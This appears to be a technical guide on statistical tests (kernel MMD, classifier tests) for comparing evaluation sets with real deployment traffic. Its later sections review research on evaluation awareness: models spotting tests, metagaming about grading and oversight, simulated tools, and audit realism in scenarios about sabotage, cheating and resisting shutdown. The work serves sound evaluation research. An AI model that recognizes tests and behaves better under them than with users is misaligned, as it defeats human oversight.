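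One drawback of hidden states is their size. A single state in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, contains 4,096 numbers, and many tests lose power as the number of features grows. The analyst must also choose a layer, and the choice can affect the results. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take hidden states as input, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B. They scored the probes by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The four best probes used layers 23 and 24 and scored between 0.79 and 0.83, while one from layer 71 scored 0.64. Prompt length alone scored 0.58, so the better probes used more than length.

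A difference in hidden states may also reflect little more than format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate exam-style benchmark questions from real chat prompts of similar length. When another model rewrote chat prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labeled 94.5 percent of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone, without the format, had almost no effect. Training a probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats reduced the error to 7.2 percent. However, all the deployment prompts in that training data came from one source, so the improved probe may have partly learned to recognize the source.

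Neither probe labeled any AdvBench, HarmBench, or original chat prompt as an evaluation. If an analyst used either probe's label as φ, AdvBench would match ordinary chat perfectly, even though Kaur's embeddings show a clear gap between them. The hidden states may well contain that difference too, but reducing them to a single label removes it.

Hidden states also change with every new model. Seegmiller and Preum used the hidden states of three small models to embed the same samples of WildChat prompts, and measured how far the prompts shifted over time, between groups of users and between regions. They used MAUVE, which is 1 for identical distributions, and the Δ-score, which is 0.5 when there is no shift. On both measures, lower values mean a larger shift. They also recorded how often models trained on prompts from one side of each shift lost to models trained on prompts from the same source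 as the test prompts.

| Shift between | MAUVE (average of three models) | Δ-score with Llama3-8B | Δ-score with Qwen2.5-14B | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 44% |
| User groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 87% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 88% |

On the Δ-score, Llama's hidden states show almost no shift over time and a larger one between user groups, while Qwen's show a larger shift over time than between user groups. If a developer compared Q with P using each new model's hidden states, the distance could therefore change from one release to the next even if neither set of inputs had changed.

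Another reason for doubt is that the size of a shift in hidden states was a poor guide to its effect on performance in this experiment. User groups showed the smallest shift on MAUVE, yet models trained on the wrong group lost about as often as models trained on the wrong region, where the shift was very large. The contrast with time may come partly from the design, since the models for different periods drew their training prompts from overlapping months, but that doesn't explain why the loss rates for user groups and regions were similar.

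Companies that run closed models do not usually give outside researchers access to hidden states, but these researchers can still compare inputs using external embeddings and simple counts of format features. Developers can run the same comparisons, using the same embedding model at every release, and also use the new model's hidden states to look for differences that the fixed features miss.

Evaluation design can cause inputs to change while their features stay the same, even when no one intends to deceive. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that such changes are possible but speculated that they would be extremely rare unless someone set out to cause them. A developer whose evaluation set fails a comparison may rewrite the prompts until they pass. This removes the differences that φ records but may leave all the others, including the file name that the grading software requires. The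 developer should therefore set aside at least one representation before rewriting begins and use it only for the final comparison.

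## How kernel and classifier tests work

After choosing a representation, the analyst needs a test statistic to compare the two collections of feature lists. When each input had a single feature, a difference between two counts was enough. An embedding has hundreds of features, and two samples can match on each feature separately but differ in how the features combine. Stolte and colleagues sort their 118 methods into ten classes, two of which are popular in machine learning for this kind of data. Kernel tests compare the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. Classifier tests train a program to tell the samples apart and check how often it succeeds.

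To see how both tests work, suppose deployment traffic is 60 percent coding, 30 percent writing and 10 percent health, while an evaluation set is 20 percent coding, 10 percent writing and 70 percent health. For now, topic is the only feature.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two inputs. The simplest one here equals 1 if the inputs share a topic and 0 if they don't. Two inputs picked at random from the traffic are both about coding with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Adding the matching probabilities for the other topics gives an average similarity of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Within the evaluation set, the average is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.54. When one input comes from the traffic and the other from the evaluation set, the average is 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.22.

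If Q and P were the same, all three averages would be equal. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, combine them into the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. In the example this is 0.46 + 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.56.

For the same-topic kernel, the formula reduces to the sum of the squared differences in share, 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6², which is again 0.56. Squaring gives rare topics little weight. A topic that makes up 1 percent of traffic and never appears in the evaluation adds 0.0001. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by the expected share, which gives rare topics more weight. Gretton and colleagues note that it may be the better choice for plain categories. Kernels are more useful when the inputs don't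 fall into categories, as with embeddings.

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. A function gives each input a score, and the discrepancy is the average score in the traffic minus the average score in the evaluation set. The MMD is the largest discrepancy that any function in a family defined by the kernel can produce. The function that produces it, called the witness function, is proportional to an input's average similarity to the traffic minus its average similarity to the evaluation set. In this example, that difference is 0.4 for coding, 0.2 for writing and −0.6 for health. With real embeddings, the analyst can calculate the witness function for every input and read those with extreme values to see which kinds of input are overrepresented on each side.

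### Choosing a kernel

The same-topic kernel gives any two different topics a similarity of 0. If an analyst considered coding and writing half alike and set their similarity to 0.5, the MMD² would rise to 0.64, because the evaluation set has too little of both. If writing and health were the half-alike pair instead, the MMD² would fall to 0.44, because the extra health prompts would partly make up for the missing writing prompts. Since the kernel determines which mismatches count most, the analyst should choose it before seeing the result.

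For embeddings, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ is a number called the bandwidth. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ and to 0.01 at a distance of 3σ.

The bandwidth σ has a large effect on the result. Suppose the embedding puts all inputs on a topic at a single point, and the three topics' points lie a distance of 1 from each other. For the same inputs, the MMD² is 0.22 with σ = 1 and 0.0028 with σ = 10. An MMD is therefore hard to interpret without its kernel and bandwidth. A very small σ is also a problem, because real inputs rarely have identical embeddings. Each input then resembles only itself, so the average similarity between different inputs is close to zero both within and between the samples.

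Gretton and colleagues note that the MMD approaches zero when the kernel bandwidth σ is very small or very large. As a compromise, they set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a choice known as the median heuristic. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) reports an earlier finding that a Gaussian kernel test has the same power at any bandwidth above this median.

A short calculation makes the finding plausible. When σ is large, k(x, y) is close to 1 − d²/2σ², and the MMD² is close to the squared distance between the two samples' average embeddings, divided by σ². Widening the kernel further only rescales this number. A wide kernel therefore barely detects differences that leave the average embedding unchanged. In the three-topic example with equal samples, 64 percent of all pairs have different topics, so the median distance will usually be a distance between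 topics. A bandwidth that large is poorly suited to detecting differences in wording between the evaluation's coding prompts and users' coding requests.

Some kernels miss certain differences between distributions. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, gives an MMD of zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so with enough data it can reveal any difference in the features. If topic is the only feature, though, it will miss a difference such as the file name solution.py. A kernel that compares raw strings by counting shared sequences of characters would detect the file name.

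### The permutation p-value

To judge an observed MMD², the analyst needs to know how large a value chance alone can produce. Suppose the traffic sample has six coding inputs, three writing inputs and one health input, while the evaluation sample has two, one and seven. Averaging over all pairs gives an MMD² of 0.56. This estimate is biased upward because it includes each input's similarity to itself. Leaving out these self-pairs gives 0.45.

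One way to set a threshold is to use a bound that holds for any distribution. Gretton and colleagues derive such a bound, and at the 5 percent level with ten inputs from each side, it requires an MMD above 1.54. The same-topic kernel can't produce an MMD above 1.41, so this test could never reject the null hypothesis at this sample size. The MMD in the example is √0.56, or 0.75, which would need 43 inputs from each side to be significant. The bound is this strict because it has to cover the worst case.

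A permutation test gets its threshold from the data instead. It works as it did for the counts of forbidden requests, except that the analyst recalculates the MMD² for each of the 184,756 arrangements of the labels. With self-pairs included, the MMD² averages 0.135 across these arrangements and is at least 0.56 in 6,396 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.035. Leaving out the self-pairs lowers the average to zero but doesn't change the ranking of the arrangements, so the p-value stays the same.

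Larger samples have far too many arrangements to try, so the analyst draws B of them at random and counts the number b whose MMD² is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The added 1 counts the original labeling, which is also one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves when this formula is exact. Many people leave out the 1 and report b/B. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that most published permutation p-values are too small by about 1/B for this reason, and that many software packages can return exactly zero. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, omitting the 1 raises the false positive rate from just under 5 percent to 5.9 percent.

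The analyst must also choose the kernel without using the labels, or repeat the choice in every shuffle. The median heuristic doesn't use the labels, because it depends only on the distances in the pooled sample. Trying ten bandwidths and keeping the one with the largest MMD does use them, so the analyst must try all ten again in each shuffle and keep the largest MMD. As with any permutation test, inputs from the same user or template must share a label in every shuffle.

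### A p-value at its minimum

The smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/(B + 1). That is the result whenever no shuffle produces an MMD as large as the observed one, however far apart the samples are. *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports p-values that appear to be at this minimum. The benchmark tests whether language models keep track of the conditions on a claim, for example that a finding holds only for carriers of one gene. It draws on synthetic paragraphs, Reddit posts and biomedical papers from PubMed. To show that these sources differ, the researchers embedded paragraphs from each with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small model that Kaur also used, and ran an MMD permutation test on each pair of sources.

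All three pairs had the same corrected p-value, 0.002997. The researchers used the Holm correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The appendix does not state the number of shuffles, but 0.002997 is 3/1,001, the lowest corrected value that 1,000 shuffles can give with three tests.

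The p-values are therefore good evidence that the sources differ, but they don't measure how much. Samples of 1,000 inputs from each side of the three-topic example would give a p-value of 1/1,001 before any correction. If the evaluation set were 50 percent coding, 30 percent writing and 20 percent health, the MMD² would fall from 0.56 to 0.02, but the p-value would almost certainly still be 1/1,001, even though the difference between the two evaluation sets would matter a great deal to a developer.

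Anuyah and colleagues don't report the MMD values or the kernel. They do report the average distance of paragraphs from the center of their own source, which is 0.287 for the synthetic text, 0.363 for PubMed and 0.476 for Reddit. Reddit posts are therefore the most varied, but these figures don't measure how far apart the sources are. Showing that a difference exists may be enough to justify treating the three sources as separate settings, which was the researchers' purpose. To compare Q with P, the analyst should report the MMD, the kernel and bandwidth, and a baseline such as the MMD between one week of traffic and another. Even a small MMD doesn't formally demonstrate similarity, though *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) adapts the method to do so.

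### The classifier test

A classifier test is easier to interpret, because its statistic is the percentage of correct guesses. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 inputs from the traffic and 1,000 from the evaluation set. The analyst labels each input with its source, shuffles all 2,000, and holds out half. The analyst trains a classifier on the other half, then uses it to guess the source of each held-out input. In the three-topic example, the classifier should learn to answer "evaluation" for health and "traffic" for coding and writing. It will then correctly label 90 percent of the traffic inputs and 70 percent of the evaluation inputs, or about 800 of the 1,000 held-out inputs.

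If Q and P were the same, nothing about an input would indicate its source, and each guess would have an even chance of being right. The number of correct guesses would then follow a Binomial(n, 1/2) distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the expected number is 500 and the standard deviation is 15.8. The probability of 527 or more correct guesses is just under 0.05, so an analyst testing at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis in that range. A result of 800 correct guesses is 19 standard deviations above the expected number.

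The analyst has to hold out inputs because a flexible classifier can memorize its training data, labeling every training input correctly even if the labels were random. The analyst may compare any number of classifiers using the training half, but should score only the chosen one on the held-out half.

Memorization can also inflate accuracy on the held-out half. Suppose Q and P are the same, but each user's messages all fall in one sample. A classifier that learns a user's favorite phrases from the training half will recognize that user in the held-out half and score above chance, even though Q and P don't differ. Variants of an evaluation template have the same effect. The analyst can prevent this by keeping all of a user's messages, and all variants of a template, on the same side of the split. The binomial calculation still assumes independent inputs, so if the held-out half contains many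 related inputs, the analyst should use a cluster permutation test instead.

Unequal sample sizes are another source of error. Kaur's samples contain 520 AdvBench prompts and 9,089 LMSYS queries, so a classifier that ignored the text and always answered "traffic" would be right 94.6 percent of the time, and 50 percent would be the wrong baseline. The simplest solution is to use equal numbers from each source. The analyst could also average the accuracy on the two sources, which would give this classifier 50 percent.

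A permutation test can replace the binomial calculation here too. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, describe two versions. One keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels, which takes less compute. The other shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time, so 1,000 shuffles require training 1,000 more classifiers. Ramdas and colleagues prefer retraining because it tests whether any classifier can learn to separate the samples, rather than whether one particular classifier does. They expect the practical difference to be small but have no formal analysis to support this.

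### Accuracy and total variation distance

The accuracy also has a direct connection to total variation distance. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels "traffic". With equal samples, half the inputs come from P, and the classifier is right about a share P(A) of them. It is right about a share 1 − Q(A) of the other half. Its expected accuracy is therefore

½P(A) + ½[1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½[P(A) − Q(A)].

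The best classifier uses the set A that makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible. This maximum is the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2. In the example, A contains coding and writing, with P(A) = 0.9 and Q(A) = 0.3, so TV is 0.6 and the best accuracy is 0.8.

A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. An expected accuracy of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1. Because the held-out score is only an estimate of a, the analyst should use the lower end of a confidence interval. For example, a weak classifier that can recognize only writing would label writing as "traffic" and everything else as "evaluation", and get 60 percent right. This shows that the distance is at least 0.2, but the true distance is 0.6.

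High accuracy is thus strong evidence of a large difference, but accuracy near 50 percent may only mean that the classifier or its features are poor. In the solution.py example, a classifier given only the topic would score 50 percent, while one given the full text would score 99.95 percent.

The bound also doesn't show whether a difference matters. A classifier will use any reliable cue, including a trailing space that the evaluation software adds to each prompt. The analyst should pass both samples through the same text processing before training the classifier, and check afterwards which features it relies on.

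### Learned kernels

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier test is an MMD test with a particular kernel. The kernel equals 1/4 if the classifier labels both inputs "traffic", and 0 otherwise. In the three-topic example, the average similarity is 0.81/4 within the traffic, 0.09/4 within the evaluation set, and 0.27/4 between them. The MMD² is therefore 0.81/4 + 0.09/4 − 2 × 0.27/4 = 0.09, and the MMD is 0.3, which equals the amount by which the classifier's accuracy exceeds 0.5.

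Viewed as a kernel test, a classifier test has the advantage of learning its kernel from the data, but that kernel is very crude because it treats two inputs as equally similar whether the classifier was certain about both or barely better than guessing. An easy improvement is to compare the classifier's average numerical score on the two samples instead of its accuracy. Liu and colleagues show that this is also an MMD test, with the product of the two inputs' scores as the kernel.

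A deep kernel passes each input through a neural network and applies a Gaussian kernel to the network's output. Liu and colleagues add a small constant to the result, which keeps the whole kernel characteristic. They then multiply by an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, so that inputs that are far apart can't count as nearly identical. They train the network on half the data to maximize the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which for large samples is approximately the same as maximizing power. They then run a permutation test with the trained kernel on the other half.

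The table shows how often each test detected a real difference in images and in particle physics measurements, at the 5 percent significance level.

| Test | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photos | Real and generated digits (200 each) | Particle collisions (3,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel with optimized bandwidth | 32% | 19% | 38% |
| Classifier accuracy | 45% | 19% | 26% |
| Classifier average score | 53% | 23% | 40% |
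| Deep kernel | 74% | 56% | 40% |

The photo comparison most closely resembles comparing Q with P. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set for image classifiers, and other researchers built CIFAR-10.1 to be a fresh sample from the same distribution. Classifiers did worse on the new set, and its creators suspected that the images had shifted, but what amounted to a classifier accuracy test found no significant difference. Liu and colleagues later trained the deep kernel on 1,000 images from each set and tested it on another 1,031. It detected a difference in about three-quarters of their trials, so the earlier test had apparently been too weak to find it.

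The deep kernel's advantage was much smaller on the physics data. With 1,000 collisions, it detected the difference 11 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the Gaussian kernel. A neural network has many more parameters to learn than a single bandwidth, and 1,000 collisions may have been too few to learn them. None of these experiments used prompts, so they don't establish which test is best for comparing evaluations with traffic. They do suggest that using the classifier's average score for the p-value is an easy improvement. The analyst can still report accuracy as the measure of the size of the difference.

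### Splitting, cost and interpretation

Learned kernels and classifiers both require splitting the data into training and test sets, which leaves few inputs for the test when the evaluation set is small. In the example with ten inputs on each side, the same-topic kernel used all twenty and gave a p-value of 0.035. A classifier test that trained on half of them would have ten left. Even if the classifier learned the best rule from so little data and scored the expected 80 percent, eight correct guesses out of ten would give a p-value of 0.055.

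Ramdas and colleagues analyzed this loss for two normal distributions that differ only in their means. The power of a simple linear classifier test grows with sample size at the best possible rate, but with a worse constant. Their formulas for small differences in high dimensions imply that the classifier test needs about 2.5 times as much data as the best direct test. They suggest that holding out one input at a time, rather than half the sample, might avoid the loss.

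The best direct test in that comparison relies on knowing what kind of difference to look for. An analyst comparing prompts usually doesn't know this, and a badly chosen kernel can waste more data than splitting the sample does. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested several methods on research papers from different fields, such as deep learning and neuroscience. Using 138 to 394 papers for testing, a neural network with a single layer of 20 units detected the difference every time in all five pairs of fields, while the full MMD test did so 88 to 100 percent of the time. More flexible classifiers did not perform significantly better in their experiments, so an analyst with good features may not need a large network.

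Training on more of the data produces a better classifier, but holding out more makes it easier to distinguish a given accuracy from chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab express this trade-off in a formula for the test's power. HarmBench has 400 prompts, so combining them with 400 user requests and using half the total for training would leave 400 inputs for testing. The classifier would then need about 54 percent accuracy to reach significance.

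The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of pairs compared. With 10,000 inputs from each side, a full MMD test calculates about 200 million similarities and adds them up again for each shuffle. A classifier test only has to score each held-out input once. Gretton and colleagues offer a faster MMD estimate that uses each input in only one small group of comparisons, so computation grows in proportion to the sample size. It needs almost no memory, which would let a developer process live traffic without storing it, but it has lower power. In the experiment with research papers, its detection rate ranged from 24 to 97 percent, depending on the fields. More recent methods, such as the one in *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), are designed to balance speed and power better.

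For samples of a few thousand inputs, computing time is unlikely to determine the choice between kernel and classifier tests. Liu and colleagues found that their deep kernel tests took about as long as classifier tests, because running the neural network took most of the time in both.

The methods also score individual inputs differently. In the three-topic example, the best classifier assigns coding and writing a 25 percent probability of coming from the evaluation set, and health an 87.5 percent probability. These probabilities depend on the ratio between a topic's shares in the two datasets. Coding and writing are both three times as common in the traffic, while health is seven times as common in the evaluation set. The witness function depends on the difference between the shares, so it is twice as large for coding as for writing. A rare kind of request that the evaluation omits would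 therefore have a witness value near zero under the same-topic kernel, but a good classifier would be almost certain that it came from the traffic. For an analyst looking for gaps in a safety evaluation, the best inputs to read first are those the classifier most confidently labels as traffic.

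## Whether models can tell evaluations from real use

A language model can act as the classifier in a classifier test without being trained for the task. The analyst shows it a transcript and asks whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use. A small trained classifier may separate the two by a detail that has no effect on the model under test, such as a trailing space. But if the model under test can itself tell evaluations from real use, it could behave better in tests than it does with users. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability or tendency to recognize a test.

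In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, describes their work and builds on it. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of evaluations and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the cues included testing vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges.

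AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a random evaluation transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a random real one, counting ties as half. It also gives a lower bound on total variation distance. At any threshold, the share of evaluations that the judge flags can exceed the share of real transcripts that it flags by at most TV. This limits the AUROC to 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, so

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

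An AUROC of 0.83 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.42, and 0.95 implies at least 0.68. These are distances between whole transcripts, which include the model's replies, so they don't translate directly into distances between inputs.

### OpenAI's detector on real traffic

Needham's team had to rely on the transcripts it could collect, but Williams and colleagues could use OpenAI's own logs. They had GPT-5.2 produce responses in three settings: real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and traditional evaluations. The evaluations included tests for scheming, impossible coding tasks, a public mathematics competition, and private coding and question-answering sets. The researchers then used separate GPT-5.2 calls to classify each full trajectory as real traffic or an evaluation.

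In each category of traditional evaluation, the detector labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of trajectories as evaluations. It gave the same label to 5.38 percent of real conversations, and the share for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. Even the least recognizable category differs from real traffic by 93.5 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two is at least about 0.935.

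The detector's written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as evaluations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

Even setting aside statistical significance, the similar rates for real and replayed traffic are only weak evidence that the two match. The detector had to decide whether each conversation was an evaluation, not whether its last response had been regenerated, so it could have missed a difference that a more direct question would have revealed. The replays also started from GPT-5.2's own conversations. Before a release, the developer has to replay conversations that an older model helped write, and the new model may notice the change in style.

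Williams and colleagues also checked whether the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. In the two groups of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues unintended goals, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, compared with 0.018 percent in real traffic. Metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task itself, appeared in 62 to 76 percent of alignment-evaluation samples and 0.12 percent of real traffic. In one group of traditional evaluations, the metagaming rate was only 0.84 percent, although the detector recognized nearly all of them. A model may therefore be able to identify a test and still rarely mention it.

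*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Simple probes of hidden states could separate WildChat prompts from evaluation prompts in every model tested, yet more than 93.9 percent of samples contained no stated awareness of being tested. Such probes may partly detect format, as Devbunova found, but a lack of comments about testing is still poor evidence that a model can't recognize a test.

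### Telling real tool outputs from simulated ones

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the new model may run commands the old one never ran. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses and tested whether a judge could spot the simulation.

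The judge, based on GPT-5.4, saw the beginning of a trajectory from OpenAI's staff, followed by two endings in random order. One was the real ending, and the other was a new one with simulated tools. The judge had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending half the time. At first it chose the simulated ending in only 11.6 percent of pairs.

The researchers then gave the simulator several aids:

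- the original trajectory, so that an identical command could return an identical result
- a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

Each aid helped on its own. Together, after eight rounds of tuning the simulator and the judge, they raised the simulated ending's win rate to 49.5 percent.

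Unlike questions about single transcripts, paired tests like this one don't depend on how readily a judge uses the label "evaluation". If the judge scores each transcript and picks the one that looks more real, its accuracy in pairs is its AUROC. The same lower bound on total variation distance applies, so the initial win rate of 11.6 percent implies a distance of at least 0.52 between real and simulated endings. A win rate of 49.5 percent gives a bound of almost zero, so it is compatible with almost any distance.

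GPT-5.4 produced the real endings and GPT-5.5 produced the new ones, so the judge could have told the endings apart using differences between the two models as well as flaws in the tool simulation.

### Cues in the task and in the environment

An unusual request could reveal a test even if the simulated tools were perfectly realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates cues in the task, such as a chance to sabotage safety research, from cues in the environment, such as an implausible tool response. The team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built its tests on Petri, an open-source program in which one language model audits another by playing the user and simulating the tools.

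To test the simulated environment separately from the scenarios, the researchers took real sessions in which institute staff had used the coding agent Claude Code. They summarized each task and ran it again in the simulation. Three Claude models compared the simulated sessions with real ones. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62 percent of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. But all three still recognized the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real sessions, and often mentioned the high stakes in their reasoning.

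A task cue, such as a request for help with sensitive research, would also be present if a real user made the same request, and the model might suspect a test there too. The evaluation could then still be a good guide to behavior in that situation, however rare the situation is in P. An implausible tool response would not occur in the real situation, so it could change the model's behavior only during the test.

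Ordinary traffic is a poor reference for judging the realism of a sensitive scenario. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. On tests of whether a model would cheat on a coding task, these materials raised the share of audits that a judge mistook for the real transcript from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the same materials left the share near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 percent.

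Kissane and colleagues also had the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare pairs of real transcripts. It tended to rate harmful WildChat conversations as less realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A low win rate for a harmful scenario may therefore partly reflect a judge's tendency to treat harmful requests as unrealistic.

One solution is to include misbehavior in the reference set. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared audits with 30 real sessions, 10 of which contained misbehavior. Each audit continued a real session, so its win rate could also be compared with that of its source session. Like comparing one week of traffic with another, the source session's win rate shows how much the judge's choices vary when both transcripts are real.

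### Attempts to make audits look real

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tested two ways to make Petri audits more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of its next action, a copy of the model under test criticizes and compares them, and the auditor picks the one that looks most like real use. The second method runs the model inside the actual software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation.

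The table shows how often a copy of the model under test judged the audit more realistic than a real transcript. The coding audits used a separate set of scenarios.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With real agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
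| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every figure is far below 50 percent. Combining them in the coding audits gave every model its highest rate, though GPT-5.5's was only 9 percent.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues started new audits from the first user messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the session it copied. Neither method alone brought the win rate to 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. In the earlier test by Souly and colleagues, older Claude models were close to chance on ordinary tasks. Newer judges are a likely reason for the difference, although the simulations also differed.

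Critique refinement made audits more realistic, but it also made them drift from the behavior they were supposed to test. Even a realistic conversation is of little use to an evaluator if the situation under study no longer occurs in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of GPT-5.5's audits for staying on the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

Improving individual messages may not be enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a prompt generator whose individual messages were harder to distinguish from real ones. But when a Petri auditor used it to write long conversations, the full audits were no more realistic. The judge's reasoning cited the audits' narrative structure and harmful scenarios. A two-sample test on single messages could therefore find a close match even when whole conversations are easy to distinguish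 from real ones.

### Human and model judges

People and language models don't always agree about which prompts look real. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared three kinds of political prompt: real ones from public chat logs, ones made by filling slots in a template, and ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with real prompts as examples. Three people and three language models ranked the prompts in 120 sets, each containing one prompt of each kind, by how likely a real person was to have typed them.

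The people ranked the generated prompts about as realistic as the real ones. The average rank was 1.26 for generated prompts, 1.25 for real prompts, and 1.53 for templated prompts, where lower is more realistic. The models' rankings separated the templated prompts from the others much more sharply than the people's rankings did, and were far more consistent with one another. An evaluator who checks templated prompts by reading them may therefore underestimate how artificial they look to a model.

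The models also ranked the generated prompts above the real ones, with average ranks of 1.56 and 1.71. This can be evidence that the two sets differ, even though it would be a failure if the task were to identify the real prompts. A judge that is wrong 70 percent of the time becomes 70 percent accurate if the analyst reverses its answers. In a two-sample test, only accuracy near 50 percent counts as a failure to tell the samples apart.

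*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer gap between real and synthetic messages. The paper's model judge preferred the synthetic message in only 12 percent of pairs, and its scores correlated strongly with human ratings (ρ = 0.80). The judge scored messages on brevity, informality and how gradually the user gives information, whereas models that imitate users tend to write long, formal messages that explain everything at once.

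Those scores measure style, and a message can score well without resembling any particular user's request. Jeong and colleagues raised a model's average score from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5 by adjusting its hidden states. Chalkidis asked a broader question and used a stronger generator with real examples, which may explain why the generated prompts did much better in that study. Neither result shows how often people or models can detect synthetic prompts in general.

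Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding transcripts from all six, and every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in the scores. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with the judge's own model did not remove the effect. If real transcripts come from one model and evaluation transcripts from another, the scores may partly reflect the difference between the models. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family where possible.

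### Why a judge at chance is weak evidence

A judge may do no better than guessing because of the question it was asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of coding and professional work, it labeled at most 5 percent of them as evaluations. It labeled more than 89 percent as evaluations when asked about the transcripts' origin. Choosing up to five questions separately for each judge raised the AUROC by as much as 0.08 over the fixed set of questions from Needham's team.

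A prompted judge also lacks the training that an ordinary classifier gets. The classifier in the previous section was trained on 1,000 labeled inputs, enough to learn that one file name appears in only one of the two sets. A language model that sees a single transcript may recognize general signs of a test, but it can't learn from that transcript that this developer's simulator always returns file listings in alphabetical order. An analyst comparing Q with P should therefore train a classifier on labeled transcripts as well as asking a language model.

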